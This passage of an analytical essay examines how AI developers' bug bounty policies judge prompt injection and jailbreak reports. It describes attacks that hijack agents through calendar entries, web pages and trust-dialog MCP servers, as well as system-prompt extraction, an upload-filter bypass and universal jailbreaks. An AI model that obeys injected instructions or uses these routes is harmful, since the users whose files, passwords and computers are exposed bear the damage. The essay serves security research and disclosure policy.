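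Anthropic also pays a single bounty for all the vulnerabilities that one underlying issue causes. This makes sense for interchangeable flaws, which a developer should assess and fix as a group, but the policy doesn't specify how broadly to define the underlying issue. Suppose a researcher hijacks an agent through a calendar invitation, a web page and a PDF, and gets it to send mail each time. If the cause is a missing confirmation before the agent sends anything, one change stops all three attacks and one bounty is fair. But if the cause is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, almost every prompt injection counts as the same issue.

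Google, by contrast, published a list of known issues in Antigravity, a coding tool it released in November 2025 with an agent that can read files and run commands. It started the list after researchers began reporting the issues. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described five weaknesses in the tool. Antigravity is based on code that Google licensed from another tool, Windsurf, and the writer had reported some of the same problems to Windsurf in May 2025. Willison (2025) noted that the list covered data theft and code execution through prompt injection, that neither was eligible for a reward, and that Google was working on fixes.

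A public list is fairer to researchers than an unnamed category because they can read it before they start, but the Antigravity entries were very broad. One, which Willison quoted on Hacker News, was that the agent "can be influenced to run malicious commands". Almost any attack that uses hostile text to make the agent run a command fits that description. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, deadbits (2025) complained that Google had closed a report by pointing to a listed issue with a somewhat different impact.

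Listing a problem also doesn't reduce the risk from it, except for users who read the list and change how they work. Attackers can read the list too. In the formula's terms, publicity may raise the share of users whom criminals attack, so a known flaw can add more risk than an unknown one. But Google already knows about a listed problem, which is a good reason not to pay for another report of it.

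### Settings, warnings and the user's choice

Google's exclusion for Antigravity does not cover cases where the agent runs commands while automatic execution is off. Google asks researchers to report these cases, according to the known-issues page quoted in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026). In January 2026, Pillar Security reported a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, a stricter setting. Google patched the flaw in under eight weeks and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. The attack used prompt injection, a well-known class of vulnerability, but it bypassed a protection that Google had promised users.

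Antigravity's strict settings are in effect a security boundary, which the default at release was not. According to Embrace The Red, that default let the model decide which commands were safe to run without asking the user. Users who kept it were therefore exposed to attacks that Google would class as known issues.

Anthropic holds users responsible when they choose a looser setting. For example, Claude Code's auto-accept mode lets the agent change any file in the folder where it is working. Anthropic acknowledges that other software on the computer may then run some of those files, but doesn't count this behaviour as a vulnerability.

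This "by design" reply is stronger than Google's because the user had to do something to accept the risk. But the clause doesn't distinguish between the agent's own mistakes and edits that a stranger chooses by hiding instructions in a document. A user who lets an agent edit files freely has agreed to the agent's mistakes, but it's much less obvious that they have agreed to the stranger's edits.

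Sometimes a developer accepts that a risk is real and responds by warning users about it. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. The sum is small, but by offering it Anthropic at least recognises that users lacked information they needed. By contrast, Microsoft ran a bounty for participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026 that excluded flaws it addresses only by updating documentation. The bounty covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Office documents and email. Updating documentation doesn't change the product, so most of the added risk probably remains.

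The two companies with rules on extracting system prompts disagree. Microsoft doesn't regard it as a vulnerability, while Google, in 2023, accepted reports of it if the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's rule is more useful because a careless engineer might leave a password in the prompt.

### Flaws without a clean fix

In 2025, OpenAI's policy excluded model problems from its bounty because they were not standalone flaws that it could fix directly. The safety bounty keeps a weaker form of this argument. OpenAI will consider a reward for flaws outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro reports a general requirement for a clear set of steps or mitigations, and quotes OpenAI as saying it can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

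A report that a browsing agent sometimes obeys hostile web pages would probably fail this test. A report showing that the agent forwards mail without asking, and proposing a confirmation step, would have a good chance of passing. The two reports may describe the same attack. The requirement therefore mostly rewards researchers for finding the part of a problem that OpenAI can repair. This is useful to OpenAI and its users, but it also means that a severe flaw with no easy fix may be worth less to a researcher than a mild flaw that has one.

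### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how common such rules are. They took 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for each company's reporting policy. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel, not even an email address, for the other 96.

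Only 48 policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). One researcher coded the rest.

Piao and colleagues then sorted all 264 companies into three profiles:

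- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them at the time, offered a separate channel without a reward.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a way to report flaws but no rules of their own about AI. Of these, 49 use a bounty platform that has its own categories for AI flaws.
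- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group consists of the 96 companies without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The policy for the coding tool Cursor had no AI clause, yet its maker had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. The boundaries between the groups are also slightly imprecise, since the proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, more than the 48 whose policies mention AI flaws.

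The study also counted how often policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope. The paper's percentages vary between passages, so the counts are safer to rely on.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
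| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors almost always accept a flaw when their policy defines it by the security guarantee that the flaw breaks. They are less consistent when the policy defines it by technique, such as prompt injection. These categories overlap, because a prompt injection that reads another customer's files is also a data-access flaw. A researcher who reports it as access to the files rather than as an injection probably has a better chance of acceptance at many of these companies, as Microsoft's grading would suggest.

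The numbers are small and give every vendor equal weight, so the flight-search company Skyscanner counts as much as Google. They are based on written policies, so they don't measure how often companies reject reports.

When vendors gave reasons for an exclusion, eight cited insufficient impact and seven cited expected behaviour (the "by design" reply). Five wanted better reproducibility, which concerns the evidence or the success rate, four called the risk low, and two said that patching was impossible. Insufficient impact and low risk come closest to a judgement of added risk, but a vendor can reach either conclusion by looking only at the harm the flaw does. Piao and colleagues don't list "the attacker could already do this" among the main reasons, although Google's rules contained that clause.

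The paper's title comes from Google's remark that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". In Google's rules, the remark introduced a programme that paid for reports of such risks. Google's point was that it should usually add protections against large-scale misuse rather than disable the feature. Piao and colleagues present the remark, which is easy to misread, as the kind of reasoning vendors use to keep harmful content out of scope.

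The study's data end in August 2025, and the largest developers have changed their rules since then. Google now has a separate AI programme and has tried a public list of known issues. OpenAI used to take reports of AI problems through an unpaid channel but now has a bounty that covers hijacked agents, so it no longer fits the group where the study placed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium to critical flaws in OpenAI's security bounty more than quadrupled on average, and that high-quality reports earn a multiplier. OpenAI values a reliable demonstration partly because it shows when an attacker can exploit the flaw and what the effect would be.

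### How much the rules leave open

All four developers reserve the right to make the final decision about a report. Microsoft can put a report into an excluded category at its "sole discretion", even if the flaw would otherwise earn a bounty. Anthropic also has sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists. OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case. Under the abuse rules that Google used until 2025, a panel could decide that several reports were related closely enough to earn a single reward.

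Developers' discretion can also help researchers. Google's panel could pay more for an unusually clever flaw, and a report outside Microsoft's Copilot bounty may still earn something under the company's standard award policy. A fixed list couldn't cover every new agent and tool, so it would probably exclude problems the developer later wanted to hear about.

Developers also have to handle a large number of reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says duplicates have risen to 15 times their 2023 level and attributes the increase to researchers' use of AI. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting product reports in its open-source programme, which is separate from its AI programme, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Reviewers in that position need grounds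 for closing reports quickly.

Strictness about AI reports doesn't seem to have been the main problem in the early years. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to act, similar to the rate across Google's other programmes. Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total rewards for AI flaws at over $430,000 by October 2025, but Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* attributes more than $400,000 to a single invitation-only event that April. If the two figures count the same rewards, researchers who reported flaws outside the event earned very little.

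The rules give developers much more discretion to reject a report as nothing new than to reject it as harmless. They are fairly precise about impact, such as whose data is affected, how many clicks the attack needs and how often it works, but vague about novelty. Microsoft doesn't say when a category is under investigation, Anthropic doesn't define an underlying issue, and Google could add to its list of known issues after reports had begun to arrive.

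Two simple changes would leave developers less discretion. They could date each entry on a list of known problems, so that a researcher who reported a problem first could prove it. They could also tell the researcher which existing flaw or route they consider equivalent, which none of the four developers promises to do in its rules.

Published decisions would help outsiders learn what the vague terms mean in practice. Google will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more and are submitted to its main programme from 1 December 2026, once it has fixed the flaw and at least 30 days have passed. These reports will show how its staff recognise a serious new flaw, but the rule doesn't cover reports that staff reject as known or intended, because those earn nothing.

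## How is the test applied to jailbreaks?

The rules on prompt injection mostly deal with a stranger who gets into somebody else's account. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is already logged in and gains an answer that the developer meant the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a poison. The baseline is therefore what the user could have learned or done with a search engine, a textbook or another company's model.

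### Information and skill available elsewhere

Google's and OpenAI's reporting rules both contain baseline clauses that apply to jailbreaks. Google's 2023 exclusion of harm "already possible with other tools" also covered harmful questions whose answers are already online. OpenAI's exclusion covers only answers that are easy to find with a search engine, which may leave out something buried in an old thesis that is online. Both companies turn most jailbreaks away regardless of these clauses. OpenAI puts them outside its public safety bounty, and Google sent jailbreaks in a user's own session to a separate channel for complaints about content.

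Microsoft accepts some jailbreak reports. A report about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is in scope if the model's output contains information "not readily available publicly". A broader category, "malicious uses", covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm.

The broader "malicious uses" clause is the better test because it covers skill as well as facts. Suppose a model reads forty public papers, discards the ones that are wrong, and explains to a user why their last attempt failed. Every fact is public, but a beginner could not have put them together. The broader clause could cover that answer even if the weapons clause might exclude it.

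Microsoft doesn't grade the severity of these reports. Staff decide only whether they are in scope, considering how detailed the response is and how available the information was. The categories for hate speech and self-harm have no baseline clause. That seems right, because a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm does damage even if the same words appear on a website.

### Why some jailbreaks still earn a reward

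OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but pays for some privately. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got a model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and again required one prompt to work on all of them. In July 2026 the company turned this into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

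These programmes pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across nearly all dangerous requests in a subject. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and the user can find nine of them in textbooks. A narrow jailbreak adds risk only if it gets the model to explain the tenth step, while a universal one will probably get it to explain that step and answer the follow-up questions.

Reliability matters too, but its effect depends on the user. Suppose a jailbroken model gets each of the ten steps right 80% of the time. A beginner who accepts every first answer has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. An expert who can recognise wrong answers and ask up to three times per step has a 92% chance, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the jailbreak, which is a good reason for OpenAI's condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation.

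An unreliable answer is more useful in some subjects than in others. Attackers can test malicious code on their own computers in seconds, whereas testing a biological protocol takes weeks of laboratory work, and a failure may not reveal which step was wrong.

OpenAI vets applicants and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings. The secrecy makes sense because a good report contains both a working jailbreak and dangerous answers. But it prevents outsiders from checking how many universal jailbreaks people found or what OpenAI decided about them.

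### Scales that start from the baseline

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, and opened a HackerOne programme for reporting them. Severity depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and it counts as "informational".

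Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because in Anthropic's words "the baseline moved" and every scanner now detects the flaw.

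The scale gives most weight to help that experts would find useful. Microsoft's clause also covers help that lets beginners do what used to require expertise. In the formula for added risk, helping experts mostly raises the loss from each attack, while helping beginners mostly raises the number of attacks. A jailbreak that made thousands of people into mediocre hackers could therefore do a lot of harm and still get a low score for capability gain. Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level when they think the rubric underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it.

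The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar scale for all developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing that existing models or tools don't. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

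### Measuring uplift

Researchers call the help that a model adds to what people could do anyway "uplift". Even experts can't measure it well by reading a model's answers. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story published by The Star, describes a chatbot explaining how to plan a massacre to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was testing it for an AI company. Developers reply that such examples don't "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to do harm, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. An alarming transcript can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't show what the reader could have done without the model's help.

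Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They gave 76 participants internet access alone and the other 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial probably came fairly close to measuring how much a successful jailbreak would help a beginner.

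Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

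That isn't evidence of zero uplift, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. If the 1.4 estimate held for a whole project and the number of attempts stayed the same, expected harm would rise by about 40%, which is a large added risk for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

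The result may not hold for later models. The trial mostly tested models released by mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. People have also become better at using them, and developers have built tools around them that check sequences or plan experiments. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are obstacles for a real attacker, so it doesn't measure the probability that a beginner could make a weapon.

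A trial with beginners also doesn't measure how much a jailbreak would help people with training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Such people may already be seeking help from models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking possible efforts to use its models for biological weapons. Andrew Weber, an outside expert who reviewed the report, saw in it "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

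### Vendors' replies to two reports

Vendors' public replies to jailbreak reports often don't address uplift. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), describing two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many services. It listed eight services for one, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven for the other. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their systemic nature increased the risk.

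DeepSeek called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said the model had made up the internal settings it seemed to reveal. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its protections but didn't say whether the model's answers helped anyone do harm. The note's vendor table marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the description lists it as affected by both.

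The table has no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. But according to the note, various affected vendors gave statements and changed their services, so a company with no published statement may still have acted.

The other dispute concerns Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In July 2026 Mindgard, a security company founded by Peter Garraghan, found that it could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, says that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

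Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, and it began an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, it said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. But a model could refuse 99 of 100 plainly worded requests and still answer all of them after a jailbreak. To rebut the finding, Moonshot would need to show a high refusal rate under Mindgard's technique.

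Mindgard's evidence also had a gap. *Un AI chinezesc învață pe oricine să facă arme biologice* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that Mindgard didn't check whether the advice on biological weapons would work. Mindgard argued that the safeguards should have stopped the conversation anyway. That is a fair complaint about a broken promise, but it doesn't show that the answers gave anyone a new ability.

Garraghan also said that American models had similar problems and called the weakness a fundamental flaw of the technology, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying Fox News. Models with similar weaknesses may still differ in how useful their answers are once jailbroken, and nobody in this dispute published a comparison. The remark therefore doesn't show that a jailbroken Kimi adds no risk, though a developer could use it to argue that.

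Kimi is an open-weight model, so people with enough computing power can run their own copy and try to remove its safeguards. A jailbreak of Moonshot's own service adds little for them, but it matters more to people who can't run such a large model. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers serving the model. If so, the attacker would gain access to a system, so it would not matter what a search engine can find.

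### When other models can do the same

Anthropic explicitly made this comparison with other models in June 2026. The Decoder reported that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

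This is a proper baseline argument because Anthropic named the outcome and the alternative route, and said it had checked that route. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits that little is known about it. It also says that Kimi K2.7, an open model, could find the same vulnerabilities. That comparison is especially strong because a developer can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Fable 5 returned after about three weeks.

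The test is weak because a demonstration shows only some of what a jailbreak can do. A jailbreak that found easy vulnerabilities in one program might find difficult ones in another, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 would no longer hold. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said that thousands of hours of testing before release had not produced a universal jailbreak. But the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company was relying on a report it believed was the basis for the order.

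Anthropic gave a similar reply to a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Tests can partly measure how much the best models add to freely available ones. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a freely available model, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Forkast reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, against about 76% for the best closed American models. On 41 harder tasks that required running the attacker's own code on a target, K3 completed none and the top American models completed 20. At that time, a jailbreak that unlocked a leading closed model's full ability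 would have given attackers much more than K3 could, while one that unlocked only simple tasks might have added nothing.

### If every developer points to the others

Anthropic's argument becomes circular if every developer applies it to the others' jailbroken models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI put the cost above $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 because its search found none for either model.

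Suppose that all four models would be equally useful to an attacker, and that the attacker picks the easiest one to jailbreak. The table shows what happens if the developers of the two models with weaker safeguards strengthen those safeguards to match the other two models.

| Who improves | Cost on Grok | Cost on Gemini | Attacker's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $58 | $278 | $58 |
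| Google only | $58 | over $14,200 | $58 |
| Grok's developer only | over $14,200 | $278 | $278 |
| Both | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Google could truthfully argue that Gemini's weaker safeguards add no risk as long as Grok's stay the same. Grok's developer could argue that strengthening its safeguards alone would raise an attacker's cost by only $220. But if both companies strengthened their safeguards, the attacker's cost would rise more than 240-fold. The email assistant's two interchangeable flaws pose the same problem, except that here no single company can fix both.

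The same reasoning applies to VU#667211. If one jailbreak works on eight services, each vendor can say that its own service adds no risk beyond that of the other seven. CERT/CC's concern about systemic weakness makes more sense than eight separate judgements.

Despite this argument, Anthropic and OpenAI built safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks while weaker models were on the market. Developers also care about customers and reputation, and the order against Fable 5 showed that a government may act on a jailbreak that the developer considers trivial. Attackers don't always switch models, and the models aren't equally capable. Developers therefore still have reasons to improve, but one that relied on the added-risk test alone could often justify doing nothing.

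One remedy is to exclude what rivals' models do after a jailbreak from the baseline. A developer could still count what search engines and downloadable models provide, and what other companies' models do as intended. Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5 satisfies this rule because GPT-5.5 needed no jailbreak. The rule would sometimes overstate added risk, since attackers really can use a rival's jailbroken model, but it would stop two developers from using each other's failures as an excuse. A company could still raise the baseline for everyone else by loosening its own policy. The Frontier Model Forum's scale has a similar loophole because, according to Tom's Hardware, the alternatives that can mean a jailbreak adds nothing include models with fewer safeguards.

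A fixed minimum standard avoids the need to compare a model with its rivals. FAR.AI has published a list of publicly documented attacks that any leading model should withstand. Other leading developers already defend against them, so a company that fails can't easily claim that the problem has no fix. Passing shows much less, because FAR.AI set the standard deliberately low and a new attack may still work.

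## Why do researchers and developers disagree about flaws in AI agents?

When someone attacks an agent, the victim is usually the user, who also installed the tools and granted the permissions that the attacker exploits. The developer can argue that the user chose to give the agent that access, and the researcher can reply that the user never chose to share it with a stranger. Two disputes from 2026 were about this disagreement. In a third, the developer doubted that there was a victim.

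### A calendar entry and a coding error

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, accepts extensions that connect it to other software. Each extension contains an MCP server, a program that gives the model tools. Users install an extension with a single click, as they would in a browser. Browsers keep their extensions in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no direct access to the rest of the computer, but Claude's extensions run with the user's full privileges. The browser-security company LayerX explains in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that they can read files, use stored passwords and run commands.

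LayerX's report of 9 February 2026 concerned two tools used together, one that reads the user's Google Calendar and one that runs commands on the computer. The researchers created a calendar entry with plainly worded instructions to fetch and run some code, then asked Claude in vague terms to check the calendar and deal with what it found. Claude passed the instructions to the command tool, which ran the code. A human assistant would probably have thought the request was about scheduling.

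Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which MCP servers to run and what to permit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts. LayerX stresses that no confirmation prompt appeared. Both accounts can be true if the user had earlier told Claude to stop asking. The two companies disagree about whether that permission covers instructions that a stranger put in the calendar.

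LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself. Under CVSS version 3, a 10 requires an attack that needs no action by the user, so counting the user's request to Claude as an action would limit the score to 9.6. The number of users matters more than the score for the added risk. The attack works only on people who have both a source of outside text and a tool that runs commands, with prompts switched off, and LayerX's figure doesn't separate them from other users.

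Anthropic had accepted a report about the same product the year before. In July 2025 Koi Security found a coding error in three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which together had more than 350,000 downloads. The Chrome extension, for example, inserted a web address into a command without checking it, so a specially built address could add further commands. An attacker could put such an address on a web page, along with text designed to make Claude open it. Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 and released the full fix eight weeks after the report. Koi confirmed in September that the fix worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

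In both attacks, Claude reads a stranger's text, and code then runs on the user's computer with full privileges. Users had also chosen to install the extensions in both cases. So neither the size of the harm nor the use of prompt injection explains why Anthropic accepted one report and declined the other.

The better explanation is that Koi's victims had never agreed to let Claude run commands. They had installed a connector for opening web pages, and it could run commands only because of a mistake in its code. Anthropic could fix the mistake without removing anything useful. LayerX's demonstration relied on features that users want: a calendar tool that reads events, a command tool that runs commands, and Claude's ability to combine them. According to ITdaily's *Architecture flaw allows Claud malware to be installed via extension*, the attacker doesn't have to exploit "actual vulnerabilities".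 To prevent the attack, Anthropic would have to restrict how Claude combines tools. LayerX acknowledges that this is hard because the problem is "architectural rather than localized".

A sandbox might not help much because, according to a comment in Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, nobody can sandbox a tool that needs full access to the system. But a user whose passwords are stolen is harmed even though every component worked as documented.

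### Agreeing to trust a folder

When someone opens an unfamiliar folder in Claude Code, a dialog asks whether they trust it. The security company Adversa AI reported in 2026 that accepting once is enough for a malicious project to take over the computer. The project can contain an MCP server and a settings file that approves it. Once the user accepts, the server starts with the user's full privileges, before Claude has processed anything. The server can reach passwords and other projects outside the folder.

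According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic declined this report too. Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so it counts code as a breach if the code runs before the user answers, but not after. It seems to have applied this rule fairly consistently. In October 2025 it fixed a flaw that started a project's servers before the dialog appeared. It also published two further ways around the dialog in March and April 2026, each with a score of 7.7 (Crosley, 2026, *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*).

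Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there. It objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1 of Claude Code, the dialog included a warning that the project's configuration could execute code, and users could trust the folder but leave its servers off. The newer dialog has neither. Users now read that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", and "here" implies a limit that doesn't apply to the servers. "Yes" is already selected, so users only have to press Enter.

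Adversa also found an inconsistency in the warnings users see. A red warning, with refusal as the default, appears if a project's settings try to switch off Claude's permission checks, but not if they start the project's own programs. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the red warning is extra protection on one of them and doesn't imply that the other lacks a boundary. That is a reasonable defence of the boundary, but it doesn't explain why users should get a clear warning in only one case.

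Anthropic judged a similar mechanism differently when no user was present to give consent. Many teams have Claude Code run automatically on GitHub when a contributor proposes a change, and no trust dialog appears in these runs. *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), by the security company Tenable, showed that an outside contributor could include a malicious server with the proposed change. The server would start during the run and could steal the team's passwords and keys.

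Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026. A day later, a bot on HackerOne marked the report as informative and called the problem a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day with a low severity. Anthropic raised the severity to medium on 22 February and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, Claude Code's GitHub tool now restores the configuration from the version of the project that the change would modify. The contributor therefore no longer controls the configuration. In May, Adversa still described automated runs as vulnerable, but this fix probably stops at least the attack that Tenable found.

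Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers defined in a project, though some sessions skip it. In Adversa's demonstration, the project waived the prompt through its own settings. If projects can't do that now, the prompt addresses much of the complaint.

### Reports without another victim

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell said publicly that Microsoft had rejected four reports about Copilot. According to the security firm TecnetOne's blog, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as plain text. He also ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses. Microsoft closed the cases because, as quoted by HackingPassion, they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

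Mynavi News, citing a BleepingComputer story, lists several reasons Microsoft treats reports as out of scope. The reported flaw may cross no security boundary, it may affect only the reporter's own environment, or it may reveal only information that takes little privilege to see. The first two are close to Chen's airtight hatchway, because someone who affects only their own session has gained nothing that harms anyone else.

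This argument works well for the commands, unless they can escape the isolated environment or reach another customer. It also works for most system prompts. TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, doesn't regard a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability in itself. The leak matters if the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security rules.

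The upload filter is harder to dismiss because it exists to keep certain files out, and Russell got one in. If the filter only protects Microsoft's servers, the isolated environment may protect them anyway. But an employer might rely on it to control what staff give to Copilot, in which case getting around it affects the employer too. Microsoft's quoted statement doesn't settle which of these applies.

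Russell replied that Claude refuses the same inputs, so the problem must lie in Microsoft's product rather than in language models generally. That is a good response to the claim that nobody can fix the problem, but it doesn't address Microsoft's stated reasons, because Anthropic may block inputs that do no harm. Claude might also accept reworded versions of the inputs it refused.

Microsoft accepts prompt injections as vulnerabilities when they harm someone else. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook put internal material into replies to an attacker. Microsoft gave that flaw a CVE, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Microsoft's refusals, with the possible exception of the upload filter, are easier to defend than Anthropic's because nobody has shown that the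 rejected flaws put a second person at risk.

### Vulnerability or weakness

Russell's reports also revived an argument about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) says the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of what a model reads, which is true of almost every useful agent. If prompt injection is a vulnerability, nearly every agent has one that nobody can fix. The alternative is to call it a weakness in the technology that makes other flaws exploitable, but then researchers have to identify the other flaw.

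The bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability, but changed his mind. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he estimates that about 95% of the time, the real flaw is what the product lets the model do after it has read the hostile text.

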